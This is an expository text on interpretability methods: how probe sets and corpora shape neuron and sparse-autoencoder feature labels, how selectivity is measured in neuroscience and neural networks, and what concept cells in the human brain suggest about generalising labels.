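### Network Dissection on two image collections

Network Dissection, the method Ramaswamy and colleagues used to compare ADE20k and Pascal, chooses labels by calculation, whereas people choosing labels themselves may be too good at seeing patterns.

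La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, set out the procedure. A neuron in an image network usually has an activation at each position in the image. The program collects these activations over the whole probe set and finds the cut-off that only the top 0.5% exceed. In each image $x$ it marks the region $M(x)$ where the neuron is above the cut-off, and compares it with the region $S(x)$ that people outlined for a concept such as "horse". The score is the area that the two share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

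$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x)|} .$$

An intersection over union (IoU) score is 1 when the regions match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The concept with the highest score becomes the label, and researchers usually ignore scores below 0.04.

No annotator can imagine a pattern here, but the probe set still affects the result in several ways. It supplies the list of possible labels and sets the cut-off. It also limits the score that each concept can reach. The neuron's active area is always 0.5% of the total, so if a concept covers a share $c$ of the total area, its score cannot exceed

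$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(0.005,\ c)}{\max(0.005,\ c)} .$$

The score can reach the 0.04 needed for a label only if $c$, the share of the image area that the concept covers, is between 0.02% and 12.5%. If horses cover 0.01% of the area in a collection, a neuron that responds only to horses scores at most 0.02 for "horse" and cannot get that label, however well it detects them. A concept that covers a fifth of every picture cannot become a label either.

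Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their main text that 60 of 123 neurons get very different labels from ADE20k and Pascal, but they mark 69 in the appendix, which lists every neuron. In that list, seven neurons get the label "pool table" from ADE20k, but from Pascal they get "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tvmonitor".

Both of a neuron's labels would be right if it were polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation for all but 7 of the 69 neurons, because only those 7 scored above 0.04 on both labels.

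That conclusion is probably right for many of the neurons, but the check can miss polysemantic ones. If a concept is very rare in the other collection, the limit above can keep its score under 0.04 even when the neuron responds to it strongly, so polysemantic neurons could account for more than 7 of the cases. The neurons would still need new labels, because a label that names only one of two unrelated triggers is also wrong.

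The two collections differ in more than how often objects appear. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. To measure how much each collection differs from the network's training images, Ramaswamy and colleagues erased the network's final layer and retrained that layer on the probe set to imitate the original network's scene predictions. The retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a different model, whose probe images resembled its training images, the figure was 89.3%. They recommend choosing a probe set that resembles the network's training data.

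Statistical checks on a single collection cannot make up for what it leaves out. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) draw 100 new probe sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and label the neuron on each. They then report a small group of concepts that together account for at least 95 of the 100 labels. This shows how much a label depends on which images happened to be in the sample. But every resampled version of Pascal contains only Pascal images, so resampling cannot add a pool table if Pascal has none.

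Yan and colleagues also give error bounds for various scores, and these are wide for rare concepts. A concept found in one of every thousand images appears about ten times in a probe set of 10,000. Their formula then allows the measured hit rate to be off by as much as 0.43 at 95% confidence.

### The text that trains a sparse autoencoder

Polysemantic neurons may be an unfair test of whether labels depend on the corpus. A sparse autoencoder feature is meant to have one meaning, so it should get the same label from any corpus.

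A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features from the activations that its training corpus produces, so that corpus determines which features exist. The labelling corpus then determines what people call them. Researchers often use similar text for both, which makes the two effects easy to confuse.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of training text in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using a large collection of conversations with chatbots and the other using the Pile, a mixed corpus that includes web pages, books, code and academic writing. Both autoencoders had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an autoencoder's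 reconstruction captures.

| Training text | Explained variance on chat | Explained variance on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81% | 74% |
| The Pile | 75% | 81% |

A gap of six or seven points can hide the loss of an important feature. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues used this direction as a known target. It took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to match the direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did.

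The top-activating examples for both autoencoders came from the same chat text, so differences in labelling text cannot explain the result. The chat autoencoder's best feature was active at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The nearest feature in the Pile autoencoder was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seemed to mean something like "referring to harm". The proposed explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an autoencoder with about 32,000 features gains little by using one to represent them. An auditor who searched the Pile autoencoder's features for "refusal" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model had no refusal direction.

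Autoencoders differ even when they learn from the same text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers that training starts from (the seed). In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. Anyone who compares autoencoders trained on two corpora needs this baseline, because most of the features might have differed even if the corpus had stayed the same.

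Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one autoencoder per corpus. Seed differences are unlikely to explain why each autoencoder was better on its own kind of text, but they could have affected how cleanly an autoencoder isolated one particular feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that fail to reappear under a different seed are mostly rare ones that respond to surface details of the text. These features contribute little to reconstruction, and together they lie in regions of the activation space that do reappear. So the seed mostly affects how an autoencoder divides up a region, and the corpus could still affect whether it represents that region at all.

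In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of missing regions. They trained an autoencoder for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on English educational web pages and tested it on other kinds of text. For each kind, they trained a second, small autoencoder with 1,024 features to reconstruct only what the first had missed.

| Test text | Explained variance, original features | With 1,024 added features |
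|---|---|---|
| English educational web pages | 0.719 | 0.717 to 0.719 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 |

The language model was the same in every row, so the original dictionary must have lacked features for activations the model produces on Japanese or chemistry. For five of the new chemistry features, the researchers found the original features that pointed in the most similar directions. The closest three to "oxygen in chemical contexts" concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk, so no choice of labelling text could have produced a good label for oxygen from them. The closest to "hydrogen chemistry" concerned personal relationships.

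Not every autoencoder has such large gaps. Koriagin and colleagues also tested a public one for Llama 3.1 8B, which explained 0.672 of the variance on general text and 0.657 on Russian, but only 0.551 on chemistry. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports almost no gap for autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection applied to a medical model. Their reconstruction scores were 0.9972 on 100 medical prompts and 0.9974 on 100 general ones.

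Kissane and colleagues' result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct chat text passably without a clean refusal feature. Such reconstruction is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a general autoencoder, but it doesn't settle which features exist. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the amount of training data and found that good reconstruction did not require large amounts, while features became more reproducible as the data grew. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction before its features are reproducible.

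### The text used to write the labels

When the dictionary is fixed and only the labelling corpus changes, sparse features have one advantage over BERT's neurons. The labeller can tell when the corpus lacks everything that activates a sparse feature, because the feature is at zero on nearly all inputs and its top-ten list comes out empty or very weak. BERT's neurons have some activation on every sentence, so any corpus produces a top ten, however irrelevant.

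The advantage disappears when the corpus contains only some of a feature's triggers, or contains them in odd proportions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that separates Italian things from others almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The language model GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". That label would make sense if the strongest examples were Italian surnames in lists of references, but GPT-4o could also have misread a fair sample. The example therefore doesn't prove that the corpus was at fault, though it does show that a sparse feature with a clean meaning can still get a badly wrong label.

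The language of the text can also bias a label. The same paper describes a feature that is most active on the English words "living room" and inactive on the French equivalent. Someone who labels it from English text will write "living rooms", which fits every example they have. Only text in another language can show whether the feature represents the room or just the English phrase. An auditor who trusted the label and used the feature to find mentions of living rooms in French conversations would miss them all.

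A general corpus can also contain only a feature's weaker triggers. In the medical model, one feature was much more active on medical text than on general text. A labeller with only general text would describe the feature from examples that activate it less strongly.

### Whether one large mixed corpus is enough

One possible explanation for these failures is that the datasets were too narrow, since Quora questions, novels and Pascal's photographs are all unusual. On this view, if researchers combine many sources, a pattern that still appears among the top examples must hold across many kinds of text.

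In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons that help a language model predict a particular next word, such as "go". From 10,000 passages of the Pile, they kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They thought their work might avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described, for two reasons. The first was that each of the 50 sets of passages they checked came from at least two of the Pile's component corpora, and one came from nine. The second was that a neuron tied to one output word should behave more consistently than an ordinary neuron.

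The second reason is plausible, but it covers only neurons of that kind. The count is less reassuring, because a set passes even if 19 of its passages come from one component corpus and only one from another, and 29 of the 50 sets drew on four or fewer corpora. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, because the top passages could then all come from a single corpus.

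The BERT results suggest that this would happen often. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of the top ten sentences between pairs of corpora and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any of the ten from the other. If someone had merged those two corpora, the ten strongest sentences would all have come from one of them. The labeller would see one consistent pattern, with no sign that the other corpus gave a different one.

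Adding more text doesn't correct this selection bias, because the sentences with weaker activations are already in the probe set. The researcher can correct it by ranking each component corpus separately and comparing the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to use several datasets works only if the datasets are ranked separately.

The reply has more support when the text is used to train an autoencoder. Cho, Oh and colleagues (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025) trained autoencoders on several kinds of text, using two random seeds for each, and counted the features that appeared under both. For the model Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features reappeared when the text was the model's own output, but only 13% when it was FLAN, a collection of instructions that differs from the model's training data. Broad web text did about as well as the models' own output, and usually slightly better. Cho and colleagues conclude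 that web corpora are diverse enough to cover what the models can do.

That conclusion holds for common features but is doubtful for rare ones. The Pile is the kind of mixed corpus that the reply recommends, yet the autoencoder trained on it lacked a clean refusal feature. Mixing in more sources doesn't necessarily make harmful requests or organic chemistry less rare, and an autoencoder with a limited dictionary will still favour common concepts. Kissane and colleagues suggest either much larger dictionaries trained on diverse data or training text with more of the concepts that matter. Koriagin and colleagues' added features are a version of the second option. They improved performance on the rare domains while changing explained variance on general text by less than 1%.

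Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to match the probe set to the network's training data also needs amending for language models. A broad web corpus is probably the closest available match to what most of them learned from, but people use the labels on particular kinds of text. For a safety audit, these include harmful requests and attempts to deceive, which are a tiny part of the web. A labeller who wants to know how a feature behaves on such text has to include it deliberately and rank it separately.

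## Measuring how selective a unit is

A label such as "refusal" or "faces" implies that the unit is active on some inputs and quiet on the rest. Top-activating examples can't confirm this, because even a unit that is active on nearly every input has them. Neuroscientists check this by computing a selectivity score from all of a unit's responses. The score is high when a few inputs produce most of the activity, and calculating it doesn't require naming a concept. The score still depends on the test inputs, so the same unit can look highly selective in one experiment and barely selective in another.

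### Sparseness and kurtosis

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, used a formula that Rolls had developed with Alessandro Treves. If $r_i$ is the response to input $i$ and there are $n$ inputs,

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2},$$

which is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses. Take an all-or-none unit that responds at a fixed level $r$ to a share $p$ of the inputs and not at all to the others. Its mean response is $pr$ and its mean squared response is $pr^2$, so $a = p$. A unit active on 10 of 100 images has $a = 0.1$.

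Most real units respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others, so $a$ is lower than the share of inputs that produce any response. If the nonzero responses follow an exponential distribution, in which weak responses are common and strong ones rare, $a$ is half that share. For example, a feature that is active on 1% of tokens would then have $a = 0.005$.

Confusingly, a low value of this "sparseness" means a selective unit. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, turned the scale round:

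$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-1/n}.$$

With $n$ inputs, the smallest possible $a$ is $1/n$, which occurs when a unit responds to only one input. $S$ therefore ranges from 0, when the unit responds equally to every input, to 1, when it responds to only one.

Other researchers prefer excess kurtosis, a general statistic for how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare extremes. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, define it as

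$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\right)^2} - 3,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean response. The fourth power gives large deviations most of the weight, and subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a score of zero.

These statistics can disagree about very simple units:

| All-or-none unit | $a$ | $S$ | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on 10 of 100 images | 0.10 | 0.91 | 5.1 |
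| The same unit, tested on only 20 images that include those 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | −2.0 |
| Fires at 40 pulses per second to 10 of 100 images and at 20 to the rest | 0.93 | 0.07 | 5.1 |
| Active on 90 of 100 images | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

In the second row, the experimenter has removed 80 images that didn't activate the unit. The unit hasn't changed, but it now appears much less selective on every score.

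The unit in the third row has a baseline, a steady rate of firing that continues even when no stimulus excites it. The baseline adds the same amount to every response, which moves $a$ towards 1 but doesn't change $K$, so anyone who reports $a$ or $S$ has to say whether they subtracted the baseline first. Sparse autoencoder features don't have this problem because they rest at zero. BERT's neurons have a worse problem, because their activations can be negative. A neuron at +1 on half the sentences and −1 on the other half has a mean of zero, so $a = 0$, and the formula gives it the score of a perfectly selective neuron.

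The last row shows a weakness of kurtosis, which gives the same score to a unit that responds to a few images and to one that fails to respond to a few. Of the 659 neurons whose baseline Lehky and colleagues knew, 78 were of the second kind, producing large drops in firing more often than large rises. Skewness uses the third power instead of the fourth and keeps the sign, so it scores the units in the first and last rows at +2.7 and −2.7. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) chose skewness for their study of macaque visual cortex, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*.

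### Selectivity and population sparseness

Recordings can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Selectivity, which neuroscientists also call lifetime sparseness, is how unevenly activity is spread down one column, while population sparseness is how unevenly it is spread along one row. The same formulas work for both, and *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies Vinje and Gallant's $S$ in both directions to the units of a model.

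For a sparse autoencoder, the column statistic corresponds to a feature's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active. The row statistic corresponds to L0, the number of features active on a token. Both averages come from counting the non-zero cells of the same table, so for a dictionary of known size, one can be calculated from the other. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and an average of about 164 (1%) are active on each token, then the average feature is active on about 1% of tokens.

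A low L0, the average number of features active per token, does not show that individual features are selective. Suppose the same 164 of 16,384 features are active on every token and the rest never are. Only 1% of features are active on each token, but no feature distinguishes one token from another. A labeller therefore has to check how often each feature fires.

Brains come closer to this extreme than neuroscientists had assumed. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, reanalysed 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of monkey cortex. For each pair of stimuli, they calculated the correlation between the recorded neurons' responses to the two. The average correlation would be zero if each stimulus activated an independent random set of neurons, but it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Much of what looks like sparse activity in these recordings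 comes from neurons that are highly active whatever the monkey sees.

In the earlier study, Lehky and colleagues compared the two kinds of sparseness in one large data set. They showed two monkeys 806 photographs of isolated objects, about ten times each, and recorded 674 neurons in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. Median kurtosis was 1.88 for single neurons across images and 9.61 for single images across neurons.

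Population kurtosis exceeds single-neuron kurtosis mainly because some neurons' firing has a much wider range than others'. When Lehky and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons with the widest range, population kurtosis dropped a lot, while removing the most selective 10% hardly changed it. Dividing each neuron's responses by their standard deviation, which gives all the neurons the same range, brought population kurtosis below the single-neuron figure. A few neurons with wide firing ranges can therefore make a population look sparse even if none of them is selective. Computing kurtosis across a network's features risks the same mistake, because features differ in their typical activation, but counting active features avoids it.

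Counts of active units are hard to compare between brains and networks because they depend on the threshold for calling a unit active. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports simultaneous recordings from a large, dense group of V1 neurons in awake monkeys. A given natural image drove only about 0.5% of them to at least half of their maximum response. The figure for sparse autoencoders is under 1%, but there a feature counts as active at any value above zero. If the threshold for features were half of their maximum, far fewer would count.

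### The scores of fourteen face cells

Rolls and Tovee asked whether cells that respond to faces respond to one face or to many. They recorded 14 neurons in the temporal cortex of two monkeys, choosing only cells that responded more than twice as strongly to their best face as to their best non-face. The 68 images were 23 human and monkey faces and 45 other pictures, mostly of woodland, countryside and food. The table gives the average value of $a$.

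| Images | $a$ from firing rates | $a$ after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 23 faces | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 45 other images | 0.80 | 0.35 |

If the cells' responses were all-or-none, a value of 0.60 would mean that each cell responded to 60% of the faces. That is far more than if each cell represented one person, and Rolls and Tovee concluded that the brain represents a face by the joint activity of many cells. They based this conclusion on the right row, because it includes only faces and so its value measures how selective the cells are among faces.

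The 0.33 for all 68 images is much harder to interpret. A cell that responded equally to every face and to nothing else would score 0.34, because 23 of the 68 images were faces. If Rolls and Tovee had used 450 landscapes instead of the 45 non-face images, the same cell would have scored 0.05. A reader who saw only the score would think the cell was about seven times as selective.

The formula ignores the overall size of the responses, which is why the bottom row makes these cells look more selective among woodland and food than among faces. Multiplying every response by the same number leaves $a$ unchanged, so a cell that barely responds to any landscape can score as selective among landscapes if one tiny response is larger than the others.

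Rolls and Tovee also used a second measure that avoids this. They calculated how much information a cell's firing carries about which of 20 images is on the screen. Identifying the image with certainty would take 4.3 bits. The average was 0.39 bits for faces and 0.07 bits for other images. The cells' responses helped distinguish one face from another but barely distinguished the other images, which fits the label "face cell" much better than the sparseness scores do.

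### How the number and choice of inputs change the score

A small probe set tends to make units look less selective than they are, because it usually misses the rare inputs that drive them hardest. For example, a unit's responses to most images might be spread evenly between 0 and 2, while one image in a thousand produces a response of 100. A random set of 50 images will miss the strong image 95% of the time, and the unit will then score about $S = 0.26$. On 1,000 images that include the strong one, it scores 0.89. An experimenter with the small set would probably dismiss the unit as unselective and never look for the image that drives it hardest.

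Lehky and colleagues measured this effect by drawing random subsets of 4 to 800 images from their recordings, with 10,000 subsets at each size. Average single-neuron kurtosis rose with the number of images, and population kurtosis rose even faster with the number of neurons. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno give an example from V1, where the population kurtosis for gratings was 2.24 with 66 neurons but −0.72 with groups of 10.

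Kurtosis also has a hard ceiling that depends on the size of the set. The highest possible score belongs to a unit that responds to exactly one input, and it works out as

$$K_{\max} = \frac{n^2}{n-1} - 6 .$$

However selective a cell is, its excess kurtosis can't exceed about 15 on 20 images or 801 on 806. Vinje and Gallant's rescaling avoids this problem for $S$ by making its maximum 1 for any number of images, but it can't recover strong responses to images that a small set leaves out.

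Small samples can also hide real differences. In 2007, Franco and colleagues reported that selectivity and population sparseness in inferotemporal cortex were equal, based on 44 neurons and 20 images. Lehky and colleagues suggest that this was too little data, since the gap between the two measures shrinks in small samples while the uncertainty grows.

The mix of images also affects measured selectivity. Lehky and colleagues drew 100 images at random from the most effective quarter and counted their responses twice, which enlarged the set from 806 to 906. Mean single-neuron kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47 because strong responses were no longer so rare. Doing the same with the least effective quarter raised it slightly, to 3.65. Enlarging the set by 12% had therefore cut the average score by 29% in the first case. Lehky and colleagues call these effects modest, but the image sets used by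 different laboratories differ by much more than 12%.

An experimenter who has only an hour to record from each cell will often test a few images and favour those that seem to make the cell respond. Both habits lower the measured selectivity. Testing a network on a general corpus can instead make a feature look too selective. A chemistry feature will be almost inactive on general text and so appear extremely selective, although it may be active in every sentence of a chemistry paper.

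Vinje and Gallant found that selectivity can change even when the centre of the stimulus stays the same. They recorded from 61 V1 neurons in awake monkeys while showing short films that simulated eye movements over a photograph. Average $S$ was 41% when the film covered only the receptive field and 62% when it was four times as wide. In one neuron, $S$ rose from 16% to 53%. The added surroundings mostly suppressed the response to particular frames, so fewer frames produced strong firing. A score measured with small patches would have understated how selective these neurons are when an animal looks at a whole scene. Testing language features on isolated words could mismeasure their selectivity in the same way.

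What counts as one input also affects the result. Vinje and Gallant scored each film frame separately, at 72 frames per second. When they averaged the responses over each simulated pause of the eyes, $S$ fell from 41% to 23% for the small films and from 62% to 45% for the large ones. In text, an input can be a token or a passage. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, scattered at random, will be active somewhere in 63% of 100-token passages, so whether it is rare or common depends on which of these a researcher counts.

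Scores shift easily, but the ranking of units is steadier. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (Zhivago and Arun, 2016) tested 99 inferotemporal neurons on eight silhouettes, including a camel, a jeep and a jug, and on four series of shapes that gradually changed one silhouette into another. A neuron's $S$ on one series correlated at 0.70 with its $S$ on another. Its highest $S$ on any series correlated at 0.90 with its $S$ on the silhouettes that were not part of that series. Neurons that were selective for one kind of difference tended to be selective for others. However, the stimuli differed only mildly, since every shape was a white silhouette on black.

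In a larger comparison, Karantzas and colleagues trained digital twins, the predictive models described earlier, on V1 and V4 neurons. They computed each neuron's skewness from its predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs and again from its recorded responses to 75 test images in V1, or 150 in V4. The two scores had a correlation of 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. Karantzas and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation that the twins capture real selectivity. But in V1, the score from 75 recorded images accounts for only 29% of the variation in the score from 1.2 million predicted ones. Errors in the twins must explain some of the rest. Kurtosis is probably no more reliable than skewness here. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, generated artificial neurons with known rules and found that kurtosis estimates varied widely in some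 conditions.

A unit with a low selectivity score can still be labelled. In both V1 and V4, Karantzas and colleagues found a continuous range from highly selective neurons to graded ones, which responded to most images to some degree. Many of the graded neurons had a raised baseline, with one visual feature that increased their firing and another that reduced it. A label for such a neuron needs to include both features, but a labeller who looks only at the top-activating examples will find only the one that increases firing.

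### Selectivity for a named category

A unit can be highly selective and still have the wrong label, because $S$ and $K$ don't measure which inputs it responds to. Testing a label such as "butterfly" requires inputs that someone has sorted into butterflies and everything else.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They ran it on about 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers, they calculated how selective each unit was for its best category.

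One measure was precision among the 60 images that activate a unit most. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of those images belonged to one category. Another was class-conditional selectivity, which compares averages:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}} .$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activation on the category and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its mean activation on everything else. The remaining measures came from signal detection, which treats the unit as detecting the category whenever its activation exceeds some cut-off. The hit rate is the share of butterfly images that push the unit above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and Gale and colleagues looked for the cut-off that maximized it.

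Their main example is unit 1199 in the layer called fc6, whose best category is the monarch butterfly.

| Measure | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest images | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional selectivity | 0.92 |
| Hit rate with the cut-off just below those 60 images | 0.05 |
| Highest informedness at any cut-off | 0.82 |
| Butterflies that produce no activation at all | 5.8% |

This unit is an excellent butterfly detector by the usual standard, since 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs. But the set contains 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 leave out 95% of them, and the unit's activations on monarchs are spread from zero to its maximum. A unit can have high precision on its top images and still miss nearly every example of its category, because computing precision only on those images builds selection bias into the statistic.

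Class-conditional selectivity is misleading for a different reason. A unit that is at zero on most images has a tiny $\mu_{\neg A}$, so the index can be close to 1 even if the unit rarely responds to its category. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Sparse autoencoder features are at zero on nearly all inputs, so the index would overstate their selectivity too. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on 10% of the inputs that contain a concept and on 0.5% of the others, and is at zero on the rest. The two means are 1 and 0.05, and the index is 0.90, although the feature misses nine out of ten examples of the concept.

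Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. Their strictest test allows no false alarms, and the best unit by that test detected 8% of the monarch butterfly images. The test is perhaps too strict, because a single photograph, such as one with an unlabelled butterfly in the background, can ruin a unit's score. But the results were similar when they allowed 5% of the images above the cut-off to be wrong.

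Gale and colleagues report that, at the cut-off with the highest informedness, over 99% of the images that activated unit 1199 were false alarms, though their other numbers for the unit imply slightly less. This figure is one minus the precision, and it is so high partly because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. The false-alarm rate itself cannot be above 18%, since informedness is 0.82 and the hit rate cannot exceed 1. Unit 1199 therefore carries a good deal of information about butterflies. It is still a poor detector, because a high cut-off misses most monarchs and a low one lets in tens of thousands of other pictures. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, and "butterfly" is a poor label for that property.

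They also examined three units from newer networks that had the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus". None had a precision above 75%, and one had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most strongly. Network Dissection had scored these units on a different image collection, using outlined regions instead of whole images, so part of the disagreement may come from the probe sets.

People's impressions were no better a guide to selectivity. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers images generated to activate each unit strongly and asked whether the images had an object in common. In two hidden layers, at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object for fewer than 5% of the units. For those units, the object volunteers named matched the category of the photograph that activated the unit most only 34% of the time in one layer and 23% in the other.

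### Whether a network needs selective units

Researchers often look for selective units because they expect them to matter most to the network. They can test this by deleting a unit and checking whether the network performs worse. But if several units do the same job, deleting one has little effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the job is unimportant. Deletion also can't show whether the network would have learned just as well without selective units.

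Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead. A network learns by reducing a number called the loss, which measures its errors. They added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI} .$$

The term $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class-conditional selectivity of the network's units, with each unit scored for its best category. Training penalizes selective units when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards them when it is positive. Twenty networks were trained at each setting.

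In ResNet20, a network trained to sort small pictures into ten categories, a penalty on selectivity cut the average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In a larger network with more categories, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, made every network less accurate.

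The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to weighted mixtures of units, which it doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures they could find and concluded that selectivity had fallen there too. This result is relevant to features because they are also weighted mixtures of units. But a sparse autoencoder adds a threshold, which can make a feature much more selective than the mixture it starts from. Their search therefore doesn't show whether an autoencoder would find selective features in such a network.

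The index also measures selectivity only for the categories the network was trained to name. A unit tuned to stripes would get a low score because it would respond to zebras, tigers and deckchairs. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita in which deleting units with strong orientation tuning hurt accuracy more than deleting units with weak tuning, so some kinds of selectivity seem to matter.

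Selectivity is therefore a poor way to choose which units to label. Selective units are the easiest to describe in a few words, but a researcher who labels only those may miss much of what the network uses to perform its task.

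## Estimating responses to inputs that were never shown

A label is supposed to hold for inputs that nobody has tried, but a selectivity score describes only the inputs that were tested. Statistical methods can be used to estimate some things about the untested inputs, mainly how often they would activate the unit. Neuroscientists developed much of this approach while debating neurons that each seemed to respond to one famous person.

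### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures begin. The patients then wait in hospital for days, and some agree to look at pictures while researchers record from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients. In a morning screening, they showed about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects six times each, for one second at a time. In later sessions, they added three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response.

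One unit in a patient's hippocampus fired about five pulses for each of the seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and almost none for the other 80 pictures in the session. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. A photograph and a written name have no obvious visual feature in common, so these units seemed to respond to the person. Neuroscientists call them concept cells.

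The seven pictures are good evidence that the first unit responded to Aniston in different poses and clothes, although it did not respond when she appeared beside Brad Pitt. The evidence that it responded to nobody else is much weaker, because each later session concentrated on about 14 people or things, with some single pictures added. Even the screening session covered less than 1% of the 10,000 to 30,000 things an adult can recognize.

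Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that each cell represents one person. Of the 51 units that responded consistently to different views of the same thing, eight did so for two things. The researchers also pointed out that a short session with about 100 pictures had been enough to find one that activated a cell. That would have been very lucky if only one thing in 10,000 could activate the cell.

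The next day, the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such pairs are coincidences, using 261 units from 49 patients. Each unit had responded to more than one picture. The study scored how closely two pictures were associated by how often web pages mention their subjects together. Pairs of pictures that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs, and visual similarity did not explain the difference.

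A unit that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of responding to another that was strongly associated with it, and about a 1% chance if the association was weak. Finding a second trigger would therefore take about 25 strongly associated pictures on average, or about 100 weakly associated ones. But 4% is still low, so broadening the label to cover all the associates would usually be a mistake. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played Rocky's opponents, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. The label "*Rocky* actors" would fit both responses but wrongly predict a response to Stallone.

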